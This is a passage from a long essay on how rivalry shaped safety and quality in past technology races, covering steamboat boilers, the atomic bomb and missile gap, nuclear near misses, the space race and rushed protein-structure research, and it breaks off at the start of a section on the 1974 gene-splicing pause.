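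In a 1966 article, the historian John Burke described a failed unregulated system that gave way to increasingly enlightened regulation. Langlois and colleagues counter that boats were becoming safer long before any effective law. Builders had replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and by 1852 many boats had a "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the main engine was stopped.

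Deaths fell after the 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues say the law had no statistically significant effect once they allowed for the existing downward trend (they do not print the test). They did find a significant effect for the 1852 law. Explosions afterward were about 65 percent lower than their model would otherwise have predicted, and deaths were about 83 percent lower. The effect became statistically insignificant when they moved the law's supposed start to 1848 or 1850.

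They also compared explosions per mile with a projection of the earlier trend. The actual rate was less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853 but more than half of it by 1860, so the law seems to have brought forward some safety improvements that would have come anyway. The projection implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the actual 47. At 10 to 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is 800 to 1,000 lives, though some of the credit may belong to better pumps and gauges, which came into use at about the same time.

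Denault, one of the three economists, had been more skeptical in his 1993 doctoral thesis. Bernhardt reports that Denault found no proof there that the inspection service reduced deaths, and gave more credit to federal research on boiler strength. The joint paper also suggests that research may have mattered more than regulation. The two are hard to separate, since the mandatory pressure test made ignorant or careless owners act on what was known about weak boilers.

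### Learning from wrecks

Inspection had limits. Bernhardt found that inspectors were often satisfied to keep boats to 170 pounds of pressure, well above the legal standard. In April 1865, the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers. Its captain, who earned a fee for each soldier, had patched a leaking boiler rather than wait for a full repair and risk losing them to another boat.

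People kept learning from the accidents. A year after the *Sultana* disaster, investors founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which became a major influence on boiler safety, according to Design World. Congress passed another steamboat safety law in 1871.

Regulators could also learn from their own mistakes. In the 1850s the Treasury had hundreds of boats fitted with the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn engineers of overheating. Boats kept running throughout, but engineers thought the device useless and a nuisance, and inspectors quietly gave up on it by the early 1860s.

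Steamboats allowed this kind of trial and error because each explosion was local. It killed dozens of people, sometimes hundreds, but others could still study the wreck and build a better boiler. That would not be possible with a danger that allows no second try. The country could therefore keep cheap transport while making it safer. But an effective law came 36 years after the first deadly explosion, in 1816, and thousands of people died in the meantime. The government spent about $1,500 on the Franklin Institute's experiments, and could have funded them and printed more copies of the results much sooner.

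## The Cold War arms race and space race

A full-scale nuclear war would have left little chance for the trial and error that made steamboats safer. The United States and the Soviet Union still prepared for one, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The same rivalry put twelve people on the moon and funded a great deal of research. Americans twice raced an opponent who was much further behind than they thought, first Germany over the atomic bomb and then the Soviet Union over long-range missiles.

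### The German bomb

Several of the physicists who first urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb were refugees from Hitler, and they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs could be falling in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He correctly assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. But at about the same time the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and they kept only a modest program of reactor research.

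The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) dates British scientists' knowledge earlier, to the summer of 1943, and notes that they made little effort to alert their American colleagues.

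General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept the British conclusion while any real doubt remained. That February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." By June he was telling some of them that the country had been in one. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that this was eight months before the first American test.

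Groves had a point, since a hidden German bomb would have been a disaster and nobody could prove there wasn't one. But Wellerstein observes that such great fear could justify almost anything, including a weapon for use against a country other than Germany.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left after learning that the Germans had evidently abandoned their project. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be," and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Colleagues who stayed told him that they wanted to see whether the theory worked, that the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, or that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms at all.

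OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department history, describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. His biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British also wanted him to leave, to calm a quarrel with General Groves over foreign scientists, because Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality (Wellerstein, 2012, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*). Rotblat also said that Groves had told him in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed for another eight or nine months, so that remark was probably not decisive.

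His departure did not slow the work. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Japan had no prospect of building a bomb of its own. The race with Germany explains why the project started but not why it continued after November 1944. Without the fear of a German bomb, somebody would probably still have built one eventually, because physicists in several countries saw the possibility soon after the discovery of fission in 1938. But a government at peace might not have spent $2 billion to have one by 1945.

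### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many missiles would follow. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, gives these estimates:

| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet ICBM force |
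|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Even the last figure was too high, and historians usually put the real number at about four. The chief of Air Force intelligence thought the figure was too low, and put the number at about 50 in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

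Soviet secrecy was partly to blame for U.S. analysts' overestimates of the Soviet ICBM force. The analysts knew from monitoring test flights that the missile worked, but they could not see most of the places where it might have been deployed, so they did not take the lack of evidence to mean that few missiles were there. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many missiles as they could. In fact, the first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviets had decided to wait for a better one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

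American interests also pushed up estimates of the Soviet missile force. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, points out that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet force. In 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. In April 1960 a working group of intelligence officers concluded that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the official estimate had barely changed by the presidential election in November.

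Better information ended the missile gap scare. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. By late 1961, more satellite pictures and a well-placed Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had shown that Khrushchev was bluffing. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favored the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

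By then Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, well after officials knew that the original fear was wrong. Khrushchev's bluff had helped create an American lead that he then had to answer. He had few missiles that could reach the United States but, by the September 1961 estimate, 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range ones. Many historians think he sent some of those missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference cheaply. (Rivalry between the United States and China over AI also involves guessing at what the other side has.)

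### Three near misses

American analysts worried that Soviet missiles might destroy bombers on the ground, and the Air Force kept some in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard. On January 24, 1961, one of these planes leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two bombs fell out, each about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The breakup set off most of the arming sequence in one of them. That bomb's parachute opened, and its firing circuit sent a signal when the bomb hit the ground, but a switch still set to "safe" kept it from exploding.

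Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. Others reply that the switch was there for that purpose, so the bomb worked as designed. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither establishes how likely the switch was to fail. Jones thought a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have defeated it.

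The second case occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American ships in the Atlantic dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Inside, the batteries were low, the heat was severe, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow.

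Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. The captain of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In 1997 Arkhipov described a different moment of danger, after B-59 surfaced, when American planes flew low over it with searchlights on and fired their guns nearby. He said the captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack. Historians also disagree about whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent to fire. In all these accounts, exhausted men with a nuclear weapon and no way to ask for orders had reason to think they were under attack.

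In the third case, a warning system failed. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

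Petrov could not have launched a nuclear strike himself. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have used nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. Those may well have been the rules, but Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to apply them. Because of Petrov's report, their willingness to do so was never tested.

### What survival proves

President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought the risk had been much smaller. The world's survival is weak evidence in such disputes.

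Suppose the hazard rate of nuclear war was 1 percent a year for the 42 years between the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, and the end of the Soviet Union. The chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war would be 66 percent. At a tenth of that hazard rate, it would be 96 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely, and then learned only that no nuclear war had happened, should raise their confidence in the lower rate from 50 to 59 percent.

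Historians also can't use a record of avoiding extinction in the way that an engineer uses a long run of safe flights, because they could only ever observe survival. Suppose 1,000 planets each go through a nuclear arms race. Whether 900 of them are wiped out or only 10, historians on the remaining planets all look back on an unbroken record of survival.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this difficulty is. Some argue that people should still count their own existence as evidence, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The difficulty is also smaller for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would have left many people alive to record them. The absence of any nuclear war since 1945 is therefore some evidence that the hazard rate is low, but not enough to rule out a rate that most people would find intolerable.

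Near misses provide more information, because people can examine what failed and what didn't. But they are hard to turn into a probability, because Goldsboro, B-59 and the 1983 alarm each had further safeguards that might have worked, and governments may still be hiding other cases.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The best argument for the arms race is that fear of nuclear war prevented a conventional one. The two world wars killed roughly 80 to 100 million people in 31 years. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent more than four decades as enemies without going to war with each other, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "long peace". On this view, leaders became cautious because they knew no victory would be worth the retaliation. Defenders of deterrence can also count the near misses as successes, since Petrov and the officers of B-59 chose to hold back.

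The political scientist John Mueller disagrees, arguing that the two powers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons because they remembered the Second World War and were satisfied with much of what it had given them. The peace was also not general, since one or both powers took part in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan that killed millions.

Even if deterrence worked, its benefits have to be weighed against a small chance of a much deadlier nuclear war. If nuclear weapons removed a 50 percent chance of a third world war that would have killed 100 million people, they saved 50 million lives on average. A 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would cancel that out. Reasonable people put both probabilities higher or lower than this, so the calculation cannot settle whether deterrence was worth the risk.

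The size of the arsenals is harder to justify. In October 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet Kennedy did not want to risk even a few Soviet ones reaching American cities. A modest force that could survive an attack was apparently enough to deter him. Some new technology did make each side safer in a way that tens of thousands of extra warheads did not. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos could survive a first strike, so leaders had less reason to launch at the first warning or keep armed bombers in the air.

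The rivals also accepted a few common rules. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Fallout from such tests had drifted onto people in countries that had no part in the arms race. About 12,000 nuclear weapons still exist, and some economists therefore argue that halting technological progress would itself be unsafe.

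### What the space race did for the economy

Politicians often cite the space race as proof that a national contest can make a whole economy more productive. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this claim for American manufacturing and found "only modest economic effects".

They first had to deal with NASA's haste. The space agency hired whichever firms were already good at what it needed, and those firms might have grown without it. The two economists therefore looked for a list of space technologies that did not depend on where American industry was strong, and they found one in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program. (The CIA had badly misjudged how many missiles the Soviets had, but it was on firmer ground about how they worked.) A working version of the paper, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), explains the method:

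1. Take the technical terms in the CIA reports written after 1958.
2. Search for similar language in American patents from before 1958.
3. Use the matches to identify which industries in which counties already had skills that a space program would need.
4. Compare their growth with everyone else's from 1947 to 1992.

The sample covered 19 industries in 86 urban counties. An invented example shows how the three-part comparison worked. Suppose that after 1958 aircraft and electronics plants grew by 60 percent in counties with space skills and by 20 percent elsewhere, a difference of 40 points. If other industries grew by 15 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, 5 of those 40 points may just reflect the counties' general prosperity. The remaining 35 points would be attributed to the space race. The two groups had grown at about the same rate before 1958, which supports the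 comparison.

*Technological spillovers* (Kantor, American Economic Association, 2025) estimates that employment, output and capital in the industries that received NASA's money grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to other counties and industries. The benefits did not reach other industries in the same counties, or neighboring counties. The contractors hired more people and produced more, but did not become measurably more productive. Because useful inventions often take decades to spread, the paper also examines the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the effects were not much larger.

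They also calculated that each extra dollar of government spending raised output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. According to Florida State University, where Kantor works, the usual multiplier for government spending is 0.6 to 0.8. The 2023 version of the paper reported a multiplier of 1.6, so older accounts of this research make the space race look much better for the economy than the published paper does.

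The study covers manufacturing and NASA's contractors, but leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and the rest of the economy. It would miss, for example, the benefit to a farmer of a better forecast from a weather satellite. It also doesn't put a value on landing on the moon, which was what the government was paying for. Whalley suggests judging such programs by how much people value the mission. Still, manufacturing is where spillovers from building rockets and electronics should have been easiest to find.

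### Wartime research

Research during the Second World War seems to have had much broader effects. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a US agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. It supported work on radar, mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments and early computing, and it oversaw the start of the atomic bomb project. At the wartime peak, almost one in eight American patents came from government-funded research.

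In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) grouped patents by county and field and measured what share of each group's patents in the 1940s came from the agency's research. Patenting had followed the same trend in groups with large and small shares until 1940. By 1970, the groups with the largest shares were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than groups with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back afterward, and then climbed to more than ten times their prewar level by 1965.

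The agency had closed by then, and neither later government funding nor the patents of the firms and inventors who had done the war work explain the growth. Gross and Sampat think the research attracted other inventors and companies, who then learned from one another. They acknowledge that some of the gain may have come at the expense of other places. But American patenting in these fields grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, so the country as a whole probably gained too.

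Kantor thinks the moon program did less because it combined and sped up existing ideas, while research that adds to basic knowledge spreads further. That fits the wartime work on radar and nuclear reactions, which academic physicists often led. At NASA's peak, universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of the people working on its programs. However, one study counted patents while the other mainly measured output and productivity, and patents owned or funded by NASA also stayed high after the moon landings. The contrast is real but probably smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

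The Allies were racing their enemies, but they ran the wartime effort as a shared project. In 1940 British scientists gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, which made compact, powerful radar possible, and the radar laboratory then developed it further. Vannevar Bush's agency decided who would work on what. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat think parts of this approach would be useful in other emergencies, but they warn against applying it everywhere.

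### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Both space programs had fatal accidents in 1967. On January 27, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee while they were rehearsing a countdown in their Apollo capsule. NASA's review board could not identify the spark, but suspected the wiring. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, and it contained a lot of material that burns fiercely in oxygen. The hatch opened inward, so the pressure from the fire held it shut, and even in good conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it. Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, because the rocket was unfueled.

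The board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire criticized the capsule's design, workmanship and quality control, but did not blame the space race. It concluded that people absorbed in the hard problems of spaceflight had neglected ordinary questions of safety. Familiarity also played a part, because NASA had used pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire. But the manufacturer had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and the deadline of landing on the moon by the end of the decade probably contributed to that.

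Three months later the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although all three uncrewed attempts to fly the new spacecraft had gone badly wrong. One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, and controllers brought him home early. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve did not open properly, and he died when the capsule hit the ground on April 24. The official commission found that the small parachute meant to pull out the main one could not pull hard enough. Controllers had planned to launch three people in a second Soyuz, which probably had the same defect, but had canceled the flight because of Komarov's earlier problems.

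Soviet leaders wanted a success after two years without a crewed flight. It is less clear how hard they pushed, because the inquiry was secret and historians depend on diaries and memoirs. A popular story that officials suppressed a list of 203 faults comes from a late and doubtful source. The three failed tests are reason enough to think the flight was premature.

The United States and the Soviet Union both rebuilt their spacecraft and resumed crewed flights in October 1968. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA replaced the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. It still reached the moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline, so it could probably have made at least some of these changes before the fire and still met the deadline.

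### The budget and the date

Rivalry mostly determined how much the United States spent on space and when it reached the moon. President Eisenhower created NASA after Sputnik but did not commit the country to an all-out race. Kennedy made that commitment in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. NASA's budget rose from $744 million that year, or 0.9 percent of federal spending, to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent. In a recorded meeting in 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the country was spending so much to beat the Soviets.

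Without the race, a moon landing would have come much later, if at all, but many of the more useful technologies would have come anyway. The first successful weather satellite went up in April 1960, under Eisenhower's more modest space budget. The armed forces also had their own reasons to pay for satellites and electronics, though these came largely from the same rivalry.

Governments often spend much less on research when they have no enemy. Before 1940, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. After World War II, there was broad agreement that it should fund university science, but Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation and then gave it a small budget. Most of the money still came from agencies with a specific mission, including the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. The fairest argument that the Cold War produced useful tools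 is therefore that it persuaded taxpayers to pay for research, although it also steered much of the money toward weapons and meeting a deadline.

The United States and the Soviet Union could sometimes cooperate. Kennedy proposed a joint moon expedition to the United Nations in September 1963, but the idea faded after his death two months later. The rivals did work together against smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine, and the United States later contributed money and experts. The final campaign began in 1967 and eradicated the disease in about ten years. The campaign cost around $300 million, a little over 1 percent of what the United States spent on Apollo.

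## The race to publish protein structures

Structural biologists compete to publish the shapes of proteins, and their public archive gives technical scores for almost every entry. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used those scores to estimate how much quality scientists sacrifice to finish first. The stakes are lower than with steamboats or spacecraft, but the evidence is much better, because accident investigators have no scale for measuring care and can rarely say how much damage haste did.

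### What the archive records

A protein is a chain of a few dozen to several thousand amino acids, folded into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. An antibody, for example, is Y-shaped, with two arms that grip a virus and a stem that recruits other parts of the immune system. Drugs typically work by attaching to a protein, so chemists who know its shape can design a molecule to fit.

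Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. A scientist grows the protein into a crystal, which can take many attempts, and records the pattern that X-rays make when they pass through it. She then builds a model of the atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern. Improving the crystal and the model takes time, and she decides when the result is good enough.

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Most journals require authors to deposit a structure there before publishing it, and the archive keeps it secret until publication, or for a year if no paper appears. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if the loser deposited its structure before the winner's became public.

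They combined three of the archive's scores into an index of quality:

- Resolution is the finest detail the X-ray data can show, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Smaller is better.
- R-free tests the model against about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it. A perfect model would score 0, and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle.

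The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate them, and none of them depends on how important the protein is.

To measure each structure's importance separately, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite it. They used only facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The predictions explain only 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, but scientists can't fully predict a structure's importance when they choose a project either.

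### When to stop working

In Hill and Stein's model, quality Q rises with the time m that a scientist spends on a project, quickly at first and then more slowly. A scientist with no rival stops when the rate of improvement, Q′/Q, has fallen to r, the rate at which she discounts later rewards. If she may have a rival, every extra month also risks losing first place. The formula in Hill and Stein's appendix then has her stop sooner, when

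Q′/Q = r + gd / [Δ(2 − gd)]

where g is the chance that a rival has started the same project, d is the share of the reward she loses by coming second, and Δ is the largest possible gap between their starting dates.

Suppose a project reaches 1 − e^(−m) of its full quality after m years, r is 10 percent a year, and any rival started within a year of the researcher. With no rival, she works for 2.4 years and reaches 91 percent of full quality. With an even chance of a rival and a 21 percent penalty for coming second, she stops after 2.0 years, at 87 percent. If the penalty is 59 percent instead, she stops after 1.5 years, at 79 percent.

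Scientists invest more in trying to start promising projects, which makes a rival more likely, so they rush those projects the most. As a result, research is least careful on the questions a field considers most important. Someone who cared only about the science would want the scientist to work for the full 2.4 years, because only the competing scientists are affected by who gets the credit.

Rivals in this model cannot see each other's progress. This is realistic because structural biology is a secretive field, and researchers seldom know whether they are behind. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory experiment on AI races, by contrast, players could react to falling behind.

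### Faster and worse

The data fit the model. Among 16,215 proteins whose structures were first solved by ordinary university and company laboratories, Hill and Stein compared those at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a priority race (roughly 10 percent versus 6 percent). Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that is the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

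The measured time starts with the X-ray experiment, so it leaves out any hurry in growing the crystal. Individual lead scientists also did about 0.5 standard deviations worse in quality on their more promising proteins, so careless people choosing glamorous topics can't explain most of the pattern in quality. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in this within-scientist comparison.

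Crystallographers had noticed something similar years earlier and disagreed about it. Brown and Ramaswamy (2007), in *Quality of protein crystal structures*, found a larger share of poor structures in general-science journals, where competition is presumably fiercest. Read and Kleywegt (2009), in *Case-controlled structure validation*, matched structures by size, date and resolution and found little systematic difference. But rushing can worsen resolution, so matching by resolution may hide some of the damage. A 2018 review, *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, supports Brown and Ramaswamy's finding, arguing that their method already accounted for the difficulty of each structure.

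### Is rivalry the cause?

One objection to Hill and Stein's estimate is that promising proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the estimate by only about a tenth, but size is not the only source of difficulty.

Their better test compares other laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to solve many different kinds of protein. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about being first. As proteins became more promising, the quality of the structures fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the genomics groups and 0.7 in other laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen equally in both. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other laboratories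 spent less time on them.

Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups, 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work, to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate, because the genomics groups may have felt some rivalry too. It could also be too high if those groups dropped promising proteins that turned out to be difficult, which would make their results look better for reasons unrelated to racing.

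Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They randomly assigned some to imagine a project that very likely had a rival, and others to imagine one that was unlikely to have a rival. Scientists with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4 percent lower on planned quality checks. In a separate question, scientists with a project bound for a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for those with a project bound for a less prominent journal. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly gave similar answers.

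Only about one in eleven of the people contacted for the survey replied, and people don't always do what they predict. The survey is good evidence that rivalry makes scientists hurry, but weaker evidence that it makes them careless, since the drop in planned checks was small. Together, the survey and the archive data make it very likely that racing lowers quality somewhat, though the exact amount is uncertain.

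### What second place is worth

The pressure to rush depends on how much a team loses by being scooped. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein examined 1,611 races that ended between 1999 and 2017. Losing teams were 2.6 percent less likely to publish, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations. The loser got about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, far from winner-take-all. But the losers' later work also received 20 percent fewer citations, and novices' later work received 34 percent fewer.

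Scientists greatly overestimate the danger of losing a race. Those surveyed by Hill and Stein put the chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. They also expected the loser to receive 59 percent fewer citations, when the actual figure was 21 percent. In the earlier example, that mistake alone would make a scientist stop about half a year sooner. Publicizing the true figures might therefore slow the race a little.

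Hill and Stein (2023), in an earlier version of *Scooped!*, describe a race to determine the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier, and the archive released it in June 2013, two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's in a less prominent journal, though the structures were nearly identical. Irvine's work made the structure public two months sooner than Leiden alone would have. Leiden's work didn't speed up the release, but it provided an independent check on the answer.

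Competition for credit may do more good than this example suggests, because it could lead people to take on hard problems and publish what they find, a benefit Hill and Stein did not measure. The archive has also been useful to people outside the races. Google DeepMind, for example, used it to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes and has made some of these experiments unnecessary.

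But scientists can also release results quickly without racing. The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures an average of about seven months after collecting the data, while other laboratories took about 20 months. These groups worked on simpler proteins and seldom stopped to write a paper. Their record is still evidence against the idea that scientists need a race to release results promptly, since scientists who want credit have a reason to keep a structure private until the paper is ready.

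Crystallographers once limited the rush by custom. When somebody announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them alone to solve its structure. This allowed competition in growing crystals, where nobody knows what will work and more attempts help, but discouraged it in solving the structure, which mostly takes patience. The custom broke down as the field grew. Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to consider papers even if a rival has just published the same result.

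### The repair bill

Scientists later solved many of the rushed structures again, and the best versions recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. When an improvement came, it took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1 years.

The delay could matter for medicine. By one rule of thumb, designing a drug from a structure requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' first structures miss the resolution standard, and about 45 percent miss the R-free standard. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best structure falls short. That doesn't prove that poor structures slowed drug development, because companies may also pay for better structures of proteins they already want to target.

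Hill and Stein estimated the cost of the repeated work since 1971 by multiplying the number of repeat structures by $120,000, their figure for the cost of solving one.

| Repeats counted | Number | Cost at $120,000 each | Cost at $80,000 to $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fully improved on the first version | 18,963 | $2.3 billion | $1.5–3.0 billion |
| All | 54,816 | $6.6 billion | $4.4–8.8 billion |

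The central range is therefore $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, and the wider range is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

The upper figures probably greatly overstate the cost of racing. Laboratories often solve a known protein again to see a drug candidate attached to it, and they would do so without any race. Methods also improve, so some repeats would have been better than even a careful first attempt. The lower figures are more believable but have the same problem to a lesser degree. None of the figures includes harm from the delay or subtracts the value of having a rough structure early. Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* (2025), that in some ways "we're probably happy as a society to bear that cost."

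### When a rushed job can be fixed

Rushing wastes little if others can build on the unfinished work. Hill and Stein give the example of the ornithologist Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If fear of a rival had made him publish a year earlier with half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without redoing his work.

Rushed work on a protein structure is harder to build on. Suppose a year of work would produce a structure at 2.5 ångströms, and six months would produce one at 3.0. If the first scientist stops at six months, a second scientist who wants the better version has to grow a new crystal and spend a full year. Together they spend 18 months on work that one scientist could have finished in 12. The public gets a rough structure six months sooner but has to wait at least six months longer for a good one.

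Publishing a lower-quality structure sooner can be worthwhile in an emergency. The first structure of the coronavirus spike protein, published in February 2020, had a resolution of only 3.5 ångströms, but it still helped people working on vaccines and treatments.

How hard a structure is to repair also depends on which step the scientist rushed. If she has good X-ray data and a poor model, she or somebody else can refit the model on a computer, one of the remedies that *'All That Glitters Is Not Gold'* (2021) recommends. If she used a poor crystal, only a new experiment will help, and Hill and Stein think this is by far the more common case.

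The Protein Data Bank's scores make many weak structures easy to spot, and according to *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank* (2017), several journals require authors to submit the archive's quality report with their papers. Before such checks were routine, serious errors could last for years. In 2006 an American laboratory retracted papers on a family of transport proteins after a Swiss group's structure contradicted them. A homemade computer program had swapped two columns of data, and the first wrong structure had gone uncorrected for five years. The laboratory had deposited the experimental data for only one of five structures, which made the others hard to check. Haste may not have caused that error, but rushed work is equally hard to correct when the data are missing.

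Even a badly wrong structure mostly wastes other scientists' time and money, and it does no further damage once they stop using it. But if a team rushes an experiment and releases something that spreads by itself, a second team can't undo the damage just by correcting the mistake.

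## The pause on gene splicing and the value of keeping a choice open

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called gene splicing. They put the resulting "recombinant" DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Most of the biologists used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 the leaders of this very competitive field asked everyone in it to put off some experiments until they knew more, and everyone apparently did.

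### The call to wait

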